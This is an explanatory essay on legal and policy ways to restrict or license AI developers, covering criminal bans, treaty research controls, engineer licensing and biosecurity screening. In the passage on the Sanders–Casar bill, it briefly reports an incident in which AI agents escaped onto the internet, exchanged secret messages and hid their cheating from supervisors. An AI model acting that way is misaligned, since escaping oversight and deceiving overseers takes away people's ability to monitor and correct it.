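# Legal and practical levers for restricting who may work on AI development

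## Ways to stop or steer the people who build AI

Laws, official orders, contract terms and funding decisions can keep particular people, or everyone, from doing certain work on AI. As of December 2026, the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China have no general rule restricting who may work on AI development. Their governments regulate AI products, large models, chips and the transfer of technology abroad, but a self-taught programmer can start an AI research project in any of these places without official permission.

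A legal bar is any state-backed rule or order that forbids a person to do certain work. Employers and funders can get much the same result by declining to hire or fund them.

### What the work consists of

AI development starts with research ideas, such as a guess that a different network design or a new way of rewarding good answers will give a better system. Programmers turn the idea into code and usually try it on a small model before anyone pays for a large one. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes three stages in developing a large model. First, the developer assembles thousands of specialised chips or rents them from a cloud company. Second, the developer trains the network, which begins as a set of random numbers with no abilities. Training adjusts those numbers using huge amounts of data until the program can write software or pass a bar exam. Third, the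 developer deploys the model, either by offering it through a website or by publishing it in full for anyone to download.

Developers also test models for faults and for dangerous abilities, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. Smith described the science of this testing as very much in its infancy, and noted that even leading developers were still finding problems after release.

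A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Compute means the chips and computing time needed to train and run models, and access to it largely explains who does which work. Company staff build the frontier models because companies can pay for the data centres. Academics do much of their work on theory, smaller models and testing methods. Independent programmers often start with models that companies have published, such as Meta's Llama series, and modify them at home. AI systems now do a growing share of the research, which complicates any rule written for humans.

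The people who build AI all need knowledge, compute and an income, but in very different amounts. Knowledge is the hardest to take away because it is in people's heads and in published papers. A theorist may need almost no compute, while a frontier training run needs a whole data centre. An engineer at a large company depends on one employer for both salary and chips. A professor depends on a university and on grants, and a hobbyist with another job depends on neither. A government can also regulate the supply chain without restricting any researcher. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on Microsoft's hardware, and Smith used this example to show how a state could license the data centre, the training and the release separately.

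### Five things a rule can act on

The simplest kind of rule forbids an activity. Laws against drunk driving, for example, apply to all drivers, however skilled, and nobody can earn an exemption by passing a test. Some laws forbid research in the same way. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey of American legal powers, lists the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act, which makes it an offence to try to develop biological agents for use as weapons. The closest counterpart for AI is a bill that Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, under which "no person or entity" could develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks.

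A rule can instead restrict AI work to people with certain qualifications. Surgery, for example, is legal only for people who hold a personal licence. No large jurisdiction requires such a licence for AI research. The European Union does place a duty on companies concerning "AI literacy", or how well their staff understand the technology, but it does not require engineers to pass an exam. Lawmakers revised the duty in July 2026, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the result as an obligation of means, so a company must make a proper effort but need not guarantee an outcome.

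Restrictions can also depend on a person's status rather than skill. In the United States, a person with a felony conviction generally may not own a gun, however carefully he would handle it. Restrictions based on nationality, a security record or ties to a foreign government work the same way, because training does not change any of these. American emergency powers already allow economic sanctions on named individuals. In June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an export directive cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from two of its models.

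Governments can also restrict the inputs to AI development rather than the people who do it. American pharmacies apply a similar rule to some cold remedies, keeping them behind the counter and limiting how much each customer can buy, whatever the customer's education or nationality, because makers of methamphetamine need the same ingredient. Export controls on AI chips restrict an input in this way. So would the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. The bill would not stop any researcher from working, but it would make compute scarcer for all of them.

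The last lever is the funding condition, a term that a person or institution must accept in order to receive money. In 1984 Congress told the states that they would lose part of their federal highway funds unless they set the drinking age at 21. The states were formally free to refuse, but they all complied. Bullock and colleagues thought it "reasonably likely" that the American government would use such conditions to oversee AI.

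Real rules often mix these targets. Controls on dangerous germs, for example, restrict an input partly by screening the people who ask for access. The distinction still matters in law, because a rule on activity, qualifications or status can make it unlawful for a particular person to do the work, whereas a rule on inputs or money leaves them free to continue with whatever chips and savings they already have. Those resources may be enough for a theorist but far too little for a frontier engineer.

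Bullock and colleagues also asked whether the American government could license AI hardware and the creation and release of frontier models under existing law. Their short answer was no, and they expected a full scheme to need substantial new legislation. A scheme covering every individual researcher, rather than models and chips, would presumably need a new statute even more.

### The law in December 2026

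American federal law has no general test of who may do AI research. The clearest recent statement of policy is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 directs officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before wider release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems. The section states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, also read the order as expanding voluntary oversight without requiring formal licensing.

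That clause limits only how officials may read one section of one order. It does not give researchers a right to work, stop Congress from passing a licensing law, or stop officials from using their powers under other statutes. The export directive against Anthropic's models came ten days later.

Later American measures have mostly applied to companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a voluntary agreement in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. By early December Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, while the FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal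 safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. Officials could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues conclude would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Of the provisions they describe, this comes closest to restricting who may do research, though the restriction would apply to machines.

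The European Union's AI Act is detailed but largely leaves research alone. Article 2 excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. Both exclusions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act after the July changes. Recital 25, reprinted in the collection *AI Act Documents*, explains the exclusions by reference to freedom of science.

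Both exclusions have limits. The second does not cover testing in real-world conditions. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a company that starts using a new system in-house can come under the Act without selling anything. Even then, the duties depend on the system and not on anyone's degree, nationality or criminal record. A "provider" under the Act may be a company or an individual, and the definition sets no such personal criteria. The Act also leaves national security to the member states, so a government that wanted to keep someone out of a sensitive laboratory on security grounds would use its own law.

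The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, and no British law requires a licence to do AI research as such. China regulates AI services more closely than either, but its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt organisations that only develop the technology. A Chinese company can therefore need official clearance to launch a chatbot, though its engineers need no personal licence to build one. Export, immigration and security laws can still apply to individual researchers in all of these places, and the June directive affected a large number of people in one afternoon.

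### Three fears, and whom each would exclude

The most prominent reason given in 2026 for tightening the law on AI development is fear of catastrophe. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations told senators in a letter that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Some of the people who build the systems agree. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, who called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course.

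Concern about espionage is older and has more support inside the American government. Executive Order 14409 lists protection against "exploitation and theft by adversaries" among its aims. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a presidential directive from the same month for agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. Employees can copy the files without breaking in, as an outsider would have to, so Smith wanted licensed developers to run programmes against insider threats.

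A careless or badly trained engineer can misread a test result or leave a system open to attack without meaning any harm. States license doctors partly to guard against mistakes like these. The comparison with medicine is imperfect, because a licensing board needs an agreed set of safe practices to test people on, and Smith's account of testing suggests that AI did not have one at the start of 2024.

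Fears of catastrophe, espionage and incompetence point to different people. Someone worried about spies or bunglers would see an ideal employee in an American citizen with a doctorate and a spotless record who makes frontier models more capable at a leading company. Someone afraid of catastrophe would stop that engineer first, and would have more reason to the better the engineer was. Excluding a brilliant foreign researcher who tests models for dangerous faults might protect secrets but also remove a person whose work makes catastrophe less likely. A self-taught hobbyist would fail a competence exam, but has no company secrets to steal and nowhere near enough compute to train a frontier model. A policy of keeping dangerous people out of AI therefore has to specify which danger it addresses, and a rule that reduces one danger can easily increase another.

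Most campaigners who fear a catastrophe from AI do not ask for individuals to be barred from working on it. The September letter's demands include binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits, which apply to models and the companies that make them.

People who want to stop or steer AI developers, either directly or through their funders and employers, disagree about how to do it. Some would make the most dangerous research a crime for everyone. Others would require researchers to hold personal licences, which a regulator could withdraw after misconduct. Others, concerned with security, would exclude people by nationality or by the risk they pose as individuals. Opponents of all three approaches think the law should not bar researchers and should restrict only harmful acts and unsafe products. Governments could instead steer researchers through public funding, without using criminal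 law, by giving grants to some projects and refusing or attaching conditions to others. Investors and employers could also steer researchers, since they already decide whom to back and whom to hire.

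## The case for making dangerous AI research a crime

The campaigners who want criminal penalties for some AI research particularly fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. They think it could kill everyone, regardless of who built it or why. If they are right, a licence or a security check would not help, because nobody could do the work safely. So they ask for a ban that applies to everybody.

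Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs the non-profit ControlAI, makes this case in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). Even the developers of today's AI systems do not know how their systems work. Miotti cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that people understand perhaps three per cent of what happens inside a model. Research on controlling AI has fallen far behind research on making it more capable. Even if one scientist solved the problem of control, a rival company or country could ignore the solution and rush ahead. Nuclear weapons stay under human command, but Miotti expects a superintelligent system to pursue its own objectives.

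Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar rely more on recent accidents. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, they describe how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own in July 2026 and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. They also point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their models outgrew their safeguards. Such incidents are good evidence that companies can lose control of their current agents, but much weaker evidence that a more capable system would kill everyone. For that claim, the campaigners depend on reasoning like Miotti's.

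### Why limits on chips might not last

A government that wanted to prevent superintelligence would probably start with chips. Miotti points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using freely available images. An inspector could therefore find a very large training run without knowing who the researchers are.

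But the resources a developer needs to build a given model can shrink. A better training method produces the same model with fewer calculations, and a better chip does those calculations with less electricity. Miotti thinks the resources needed for superintelligence could become so small within a few years that nobody could monitor them, and that terrorists might then be able to build it.

Developers measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations today (a one followed by 26 zeros) and governments cap training at 10²⁴, a hundredth of that. If researchers keep publishing better methods that halve the requirement every year, the dangerous model will fit under the cap after seven years, without anyone smuggling chips or breaking the cap.

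Miotti concludes from this that governments should act soon. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, concludes that the research must also stop.

### Article VIII of the draft treaty

The institute's proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders. The drafters call the text illustrative and its numbers guesses, and say they are not well versed in international law.

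The draft also bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance to a new body, the International Superintelligence Agency, but could carry out smaller ones freely. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared and monitored building.

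Article VIII then deals with ideas. It defines five kinds of restricted research:

- Better methods for making frontier models, if they would make the models more capable or make AI cheaper to develop, deploy or use. "Methods" includes network designs, training algorithms and ways of choosing or generating data. Writing better prompts for a finished model does not count, because the model itself stays the same.
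- Ways of spreading training across scattered computers, or of training on hardware that ordinary consumers can buy. These would let people avoid the monitored buildings.
- Approaches to AI other than machine learning, the family of techniques in which a system learns from data.
- Advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A Research Controls division inside the agency would class each restricted research activity as either controlled or banned. Scientists could continue controlled research, but their government would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Governments could not carry out banned research themselves and would have to prevent anyone else in their territory from doing it. The article contains no test for telling controlled research from banned research, so the division could use it to create either a reporting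 scheme or a near-total ban.

Every member state would have a representative in the division, which would answer researchers' questions about the boundaries and redraw them as the science changed. The agency's director-general would normally submit proposed boundary changes to an Executive Council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Executive Council would seek consensus. If it couldn't reach one, it would decide by simple majority vote after 24 hours. If delay posed a security risk, the director-general could move the boundary for 30 days without a vote, which could make a scientist's project restricted immediately.

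The draft also forbids states to assist or encourage banned research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. This binds only governments, so a professor at a private university would not violate the treaty by lecturing on such research. But states would have to stop banned research within their borders, and Article IX provides for monitoring researchers and requires penalties strong enough to deter them. A national law that carried out these duties would probably cover the professor, and might cover a journal that published the research. In a note, the drafters suggest that states could explore making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity.

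### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. The definition of superintelligence changed between those dates. The first summary covered AI that matches human abilities, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. As Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill instead covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A model that only equalled people at many tasks would have met the first summary's definition but might not meet the bill's.

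The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, which Stan describes as those trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.

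People who violated the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which the trade outlet MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution.

Accounts differ on how far the ban extends. Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan, drawing on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because a ban on every model capable of deception could cover products that people use now. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*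 (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the forbidden traits.

The July incident supports Reason's point. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the OpenAI agents had tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors, which is hard to call anything but deception. The sponsors might reply that they mean to cover existing systems too, since their new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. That would be consistent, but it makes the bill much broader than a ban on future systems.

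Some staff at the affected companies support the bill. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares many of the sponsors' worries, praised them but wanted "a more measured approach".

The bill had no number when the sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti said it was unlikely to pass in a Congress with Republican majorities. It was still a proposal in December 2026. Unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

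### Alex Sobel's bill

The British proposal has a longer list of crimes and a higher maximum sentence. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), the Labour MP Alex Sobel argued for making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. He introduced a bill to do so on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted the bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

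ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, evade or displace the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not require the system to outperform people at mental tasks.

People may not realise that a system meets this definition until it is too late, so the draft also covers "precursors". One is compute, and its main suppliers would have to record who uses it and why. Others are skills that bring a model closer to superintelligence: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction. The draft also covers "accelerants", which are scientific goals that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. It names only automated AI research,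 but the Home Secretary could add others by regulation.

It would be a crime to develop superintelligence, or facilitate its development, intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Work designed to make a model materially better at one of the listed skills would count as facilitating. Someone charged with intentional development or facilitation could not argue in their defence that the work would have brought benefits or that it was a side project of other research. Individuals could receive up to life in prison, and companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The same maximum penalties would apply to anyone who intentionally engages in automated AI research.

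The bill has little chance of becoming law. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, which lacks government sponsorship, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely pass. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers would not support it but were exploring narrower measures on national security. No ban was in force in December 2026. Sobel hopes partly to put pressure on the government, and wrote that the bill would force it to reckon with the threat. Sobel also called for AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

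### An engineer, a student and a hobbyist

Suppose an engineer at a large company is working on a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The draft treaty would require the government to stop the run because it is a hundred times the cap. The company could not argue that it only wanted a better coding assistant, because the treaty treats any unauthorised run over the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. If the engineer also improved the training method, that would be restricted research. National law would determine the punishment.

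The Sanders–Casar bill would make it a crime for the same engineer to continue during the pause, however far the model was from superintelligence, because the run is ten times over the bill's threshold. The engineer could face up to 20 years in prison, although the sponsors' summary does not explain how prosecutors would choose between the executive who ordered the run and the staff who carried it out.

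In London, prosecutors using Sobel's bill would ask about the purpose of the run, because ControlAI's draft sets no threshold for the number of operations. If the company designed the run to make its model better at hacking autonomously, anyone who knowingly took part could face life imprisonment. If the model became better at hacking by accident, the court would presume that there was a substantial risk and consider whether a reasonable expert would have gone ahead. An engineer could escape conviction by proving three things: that they lacked intent, that the danger was not reasonably knowable, and that they took every reasonable step to avoid it. The second would be hard to prove for an engineer who reads the model's test results every day. Judges would have to consider the engineer's seniority when sentencing.

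Suppose a doctoral student finds a way to train models with half the usual computation. She tests it on small models, using a few university chips, and puts the paper online. Her experiments are far below every limit in the treaty, but her idea is restricted research because it makes AI cheaper to develop. If the Research Controls division classes it as controlled, she can continue under supervision. If the division bans it, her government must stop her and cannot fund her work, and her supervisor and publisher could be in trouble too.

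The American bill would probably not penalise the student. The sponsors' summaries cover people who build and deploy systems, and include no offence of publishing a method. They do include penalties for anyone who tries to circumvent the pause, so she might be at risk if she designed the method to help a company stay just under 10²⁵ operations.

Her position in Britain is less clear. Cheaper training is not one of the listed skills, and a human doing research by hand has not automated anything. A prosecutor could still argue that she recklessly facilitated superintelligence by making it more affordable. The Home Secretary could settle the question by adding cheaper training to the list of accelerants, since it fits the general definition well.

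A hobbyist training a small model on a home computer seems the least likely of the three to commit a crime. Under the treaty, he could do nearly anything. A computer a tenth as fast as an H100 would take more than three years to reach 10²² operations, the reporting threshold. He would risk violating the treaty only if he linked his computer with enough others to exceed the 16-chip limit, or worked out a better way to train models on home computers. The American pause would not affect him, although a ban on models that can deceive people might, if it applies to systems of every size.

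Sobel's bill is the one he should worry about. Suppose he leaves an AI agent running overnight to choose its own experiments and rewrite the training code for his small model. The bill's definition of automated AI research appears to cover this, because the agent decides what to try and no person approves each stage. The definition has no exception for small projects, so he could in theory receive a life sentence. He would have to rely on prosecutors not to charge him, though a sensible one surely wouldn't.

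### Would a ban on large training runs be enough?

The student's case is the hardest for the advocates, because she has not made anything dangerous. Somebody else would have to use her method in a training run to do that, and the government could stop the run. If training comes to need less computation, the draft treaty lets the agency lower the cap on operations and the number of chips people may keep undeclared, and in an emergency it can do so the same day. The agency could keep lowering both without restricting what anyone may study.

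Advocates base their reply on the treaty's stated purpose of stopping research that would undermine its other measures. The cap can fall only so far before it covers ordinary computers. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only about a week to perform 10²². If a dangerous model needed no more than that, inspectors would have to monitor every university department and small company with a few good chips. After several more improvements, they would have to monitor people's homes. A government also cannot take back a method once it is public, and officials may learn about it at the same time as everyone else.

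A limit on training operations could also miss a new kind of AI. In a note to Article VIII, the drafters give the example of AlphaGo, one of the best systems of 2016, which does not fit neatly into the stages developers use to build models today.

How persuasive this argument is depends largely on how long the ban has to last. For a two-year pause, a limit on training runs might well be enough. If the computation needed for a dangerous model halved every year, it would fall to a quarter over that time, and officials could allow for this by setting a lower cap at the start. Under a permanent ban, any fixed margin would eventually run out. Both bills would ban superintelligence permanently, yet neither clearly forbids the student's work. If Miotti is right about algorithms, both bills will need to be revisited.

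The case for a separate ban also depends on whether researchers can keep improving training methods without large experiments. Methods that work on a small model often fail on a large one. If researchers need large training runs to find out which ideas work, a cap on those runs also slows their research, and a separate ban adds less than its advocates suppose. AI agents that can test thousands of ideas on small models would weaken this objection, which may be why ControlAI singled out automated research.

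The treaty's ban has serious drawbacks, even apart from the objections courts might raise about vagueness and free speech. Its wording covers anything that makes AI cheaper to use, including a technique that lets a hospital run a diagnostic program on an older computer. It could also affect safety research, because a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably tends to make it more useful too. The treaty is not meant to end such work. It allows medical exceptions to its training limits and provides for voluntary funding of safety research. Even so, a safety researcher with a new training method would have to wait for the division to decide whether the method was controlled or banned.

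A narrower crime would avoid much of this. Governments could ban only research into training on scattered or consumer hardware, which most directly helps people escape monitoring, and leave the rest of computer science alone. The institute would probably answer that ordinary efficiency improvements also make monitoring easier to escape, only more slowly. It also rejects taking smaller steps first and keeping a shutdown in reserve, because it considers the situation "already clearly out-of-hand" and doubts that it will become much clearer before it is too late.

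## The case for licensing AI engineers individually

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants to make AI engineering a licensed profession like medicine. Unlike supporters of a criminal ban, she thinks that qualified people could build AI safely, but that many of the people now building it are not qualified.

Sharma's (2025) worries are also more ordinary than superintelligence. She begins with the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out during the Covid-19 pandemic to diagnose patients or predict the spread of the disease, some of which were built, tested and deployed within four weeks. Researchers who later reviewed the tools found basic errors in the training and testing and judged none of them ready for real patients, though hospitals were already using some.

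Sharma separates technical errors, which make a system inaccurate, from ethical ones, which make it illegitimate. It is a technical error to train a house-price model on Seattle data and use it in Oaxaca, and an ethical one to sell a half-finished diagnostic tool to desperate hospitals. Customers can rarely see either kind, and engineers find it hard to remove a fault once training has built it in. Sharma therefore wants the law to regulate engineers before there is a product to inspect.

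### Who would need a licence

Only people who build commercial AI products would need a licence. Sharma exempts academic research and open-source work, in which programmers publish their code for anyone to use, reasoning that a doctor who studies a new treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine. The engineer at a large company in the previous section would therefore need a licence, but the doctoral student who halves the cost of training and the hobbyist would not, unless they started selling what they made. The draft treaty takes almost the opposite approach, and its drafters are very concerned about the student.

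*Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma 2023), an earlier and shorter version of the argument, left open whether Congress or the states should pass the licensing law. Sharma now prefers a single federal licensing board, since AI products easily cross state lines. The board would decide what counts as AI engineering. Training a model surely would count, but compiling the data or testing the finished model might not. Sharma would rather not fix the definition in the statute, because professions change. Nurse practitioners, for example, now do work that only doctors used to do.

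Applicants would have to study at an accredited university and show that they were competent. Sharma would let the board decide whether they must do so through an exam, some years of work experience or both. But she wants degree courses to cover safety, security and ethics, which very few AI programmes require.

The board and the professional associations would then write the standards. Sharma's example to follow is the manual American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts worked on it for six years, reviewing research, testing draft criteria in the field and inviting public criticism. She calls the existing AI standards, including those of the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, threadbare by comparison.

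She acknowledges that state medical boards are short of staff and money and let too much poor care pass, and that boards run by practitioners tend to keep newcomers out. So she would give at least half of the board seats reserved for engineers to people who no longer practise, or never did, and add members of the public. A separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the standards.

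### Malpractice and the loss of a licence

An engineer who broke the standards could face a disciplinary tribunal, a court or both. Suppose a colleague complains that an engineer never checked the training data for private information. The tribunal would investigate, hold a hearing if the matter was serious, and allow an appeal. It could order further training, impose a fine, restrict the engineer to certain work, or suspend or revoke the licence. Revocation would disqualify the engineer from building commercial AI for any employer.

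A tribunal could punish bad practice without proof of a concrete personal injury, which is a large advantage over a court. American judges dismiss many lawsuits because the plaintiff cannot show such an injury, and AI often does a small amount of harm to each of many people.

People who could show an injury could sue the engineer for malpractice. The jury would have to defer to what experts in the field accept as proper practice, a test called customary care, whereas a jury in an ordinary negligence case may decide that everyone in an industry is careless. A doctor who follows a minority view is protected from liability if responsible experts support it, and an engineer would be too. Sharma presents this as protection for careful engineers. Victims would also benefit, because a professional cannot use a contract to escape liability to outsiders, and because employers would probably buy insurance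 that could pay the damages.

Sharma would make whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for the whole product, even if several hundred people worked on it. She takes this rule from the 1981 collapse of the walkways at the Hyatt Regency in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had approved a design change orally, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistake. The American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Such a rule may suit the industry of 2026 better than a licence to write code, because AI agents now write so much of the code while the law can still require a human to approve the final product.

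### Why not license the company or the model?

A model licence allows a particular system to be trained or released. The MONITOR Act would work this way by requiring approval before release. A company licence allows an organisation to do the work, like the charters in the Sanders–Casar bill. Under either, staff need no permission of their own, so an engineer dismissed from one company for recklessness could start at another the following week. A personal licence applies wherever the engineer works, so an engineer who lost it could not do the licensed work for any employer.

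Sharma distrusts company rules mainly because companies make money from speed. Google built a tool that could identify strangers by their faces and decided it was too dangerous to release. Clearview AI, a start-up, then released a tool that did the same thing. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, its rivals rushed to release systems they had been holding back. Engineers who object to such decisions can argue or resign, and if their licences were at stake, they could also refuse. A hospital cannot order a doctor to see so many patients that the care becomes malpractice. Similarly, if the AI engineering profession decided that publishing highly capable models was wrong, Meta could not order its engineers to do it.

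She also thinks officials are too slow and too poorly paid to write detailed engineering rules. Some of their rules depend on how much computation was used in training, so they miss small models that do harm. Company licences would favour established companies, whereas an engineer with a personal licence could leave and show it to investors. She would keep some government regulation, but in a supporting role.

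A doctor's refusal carries weight because the hospital cannot hand the patients to someone without a licence, and a compulsory licence would give engineers the same leverage. But that leverage depends on a clear professional standard. Where experts disagree, the standard of customary care protects engineers on both sides, so a company in a hurry could look for another licensed engineer who was willing to sign.

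### Is there enough agreement to write an exam?

Bryan Choi, another American law professor, has considered holding software engineers to a professional standard in malpractice cases, but doubts that this would suit AI engineers because their field is young and has no consensus on good practice. Sharma concludes the opposite, that professionalising the field would force it to mature. American doctors brought in licences and stricter schools while medical science was still developing. In the mid-1800s, before these reforms, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and surgeons who dropped an instrument picked it up and kept using it. Even now, doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work.

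Early standards could also be crude. Sharma points out that people are building models without the basic statistics to tell whether the design suits its purpose, and a board could forbid that now. It could also require red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. This reply is convincing for products like the Covid tools, because the reviewers already knew what the developers had done wrong. It is much less convincing for frontier models. A board could require a test for dangerous abilities, but it could not honestly certify that an engineer who ran the test knew the model was safe. A six-year standards process would also be far too slow for models that companies replace several times a year.

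The other objection is that the industry would never accept licensing. Sharma admits that a field with "libertarian undertones" will not change quickly. She expects engineers to be more willing to follow standards they helped to write, and thinks they would value the insurance and the power to say no to their managers. She also expects the fear of losing their livelihood to make engineers avoid anything close to a violation. Some critics object that executives, not engineers, decide what to build. She answers that executives do not know enough to judge what is feasible or wise without their engineers.

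Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, proposed a more modest measure, an oath for AI engineers, in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (2025). Without a licence, there is nothing to take away from an engineer who breaks the oath. According to Fordham University, a witness mentioned Sharma's paper at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing.

### An exam that hardly anyone took

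The United States has already tried to license software engineers. States license engineers, and the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) writes the exams. A group of engineering bodies campaigned for more than two years to add a software exam, arguing that programs now run emergency dispatch services and power grids. The National Society of Professional Engineers cited a survey in which nearly 63 per cent of software engineers agreed that they should be licensed if their work affected public health, safety or welfare. NCEES approved the plan after ten state licensing boards wrote in support.

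NCEES first offered the exam in 2013. By the time NCEES decided to stop, 81 candidates had taken it over five sittings, and only 19 people had registered for the April 2018 sitting. NCEES rules require a review when an exam has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. A committee reviewed the exam in January 2018 and recommended dropping it, the board agreed in February, and it was last given in April 2019, according to NCEES's announcement. NCEES figures for one year list 16 first-time candidates in software and 1,608 in electrical power.

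Part of the trouble was that candidates had to pass a general test of engineering fundamentals before taking the exam, and many competent programmers had never studied the material, according to Collins, an engineering dean who sat on a licensing committee. Programmers also had little reason to take the exam, because they could keep working without the licence.

That last point limits what the episode can prove about Sharma's plan, because her licence would be compulsory. But the failure does suggest that few engineers would get a licence voluntarily for the benefits she promises, even though a majority said in the survey that they liked the principle. It also shows how easily an exam can exclude the people it is meant for. AI companies hire mathematicians, physicists and people who taught themselves, and a board that insisted on one kind of degree would shut out some capable engineers. Bruce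 Schneier, a computer security expert, saw the appeal of Sharma's proposal but doubted that it was feasible (*Licensing AI Engineers*, 2024, records his "mixed feelings").

### Keeping people away from dangerous germs

Biology already has rules that disqualify people from some work. American laboratories that handle "select agents", a category of dangerous germs and poisons that includes anthrax and ricin, must register with the government, and everyone with access to them must pass a security check.

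The laboratory begins by asking the Federal Select Agent Program to approve a named person. That person sends a form and fingerprints to the FBI, which searches its records for anything that makes them a "restricted person". The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* lists the grounds, including:

- a conviction or pending charge for a crime that carries more than a year in prison;
- being a fugitive, using illegal drugs or being in the country unlawfully;
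- a past commitment to a mental institution or a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces;
- membership of a terrorist organisation;
- nationality of a country that the United States considers a sponsor of terrorism, unless the person is a permanent resident.

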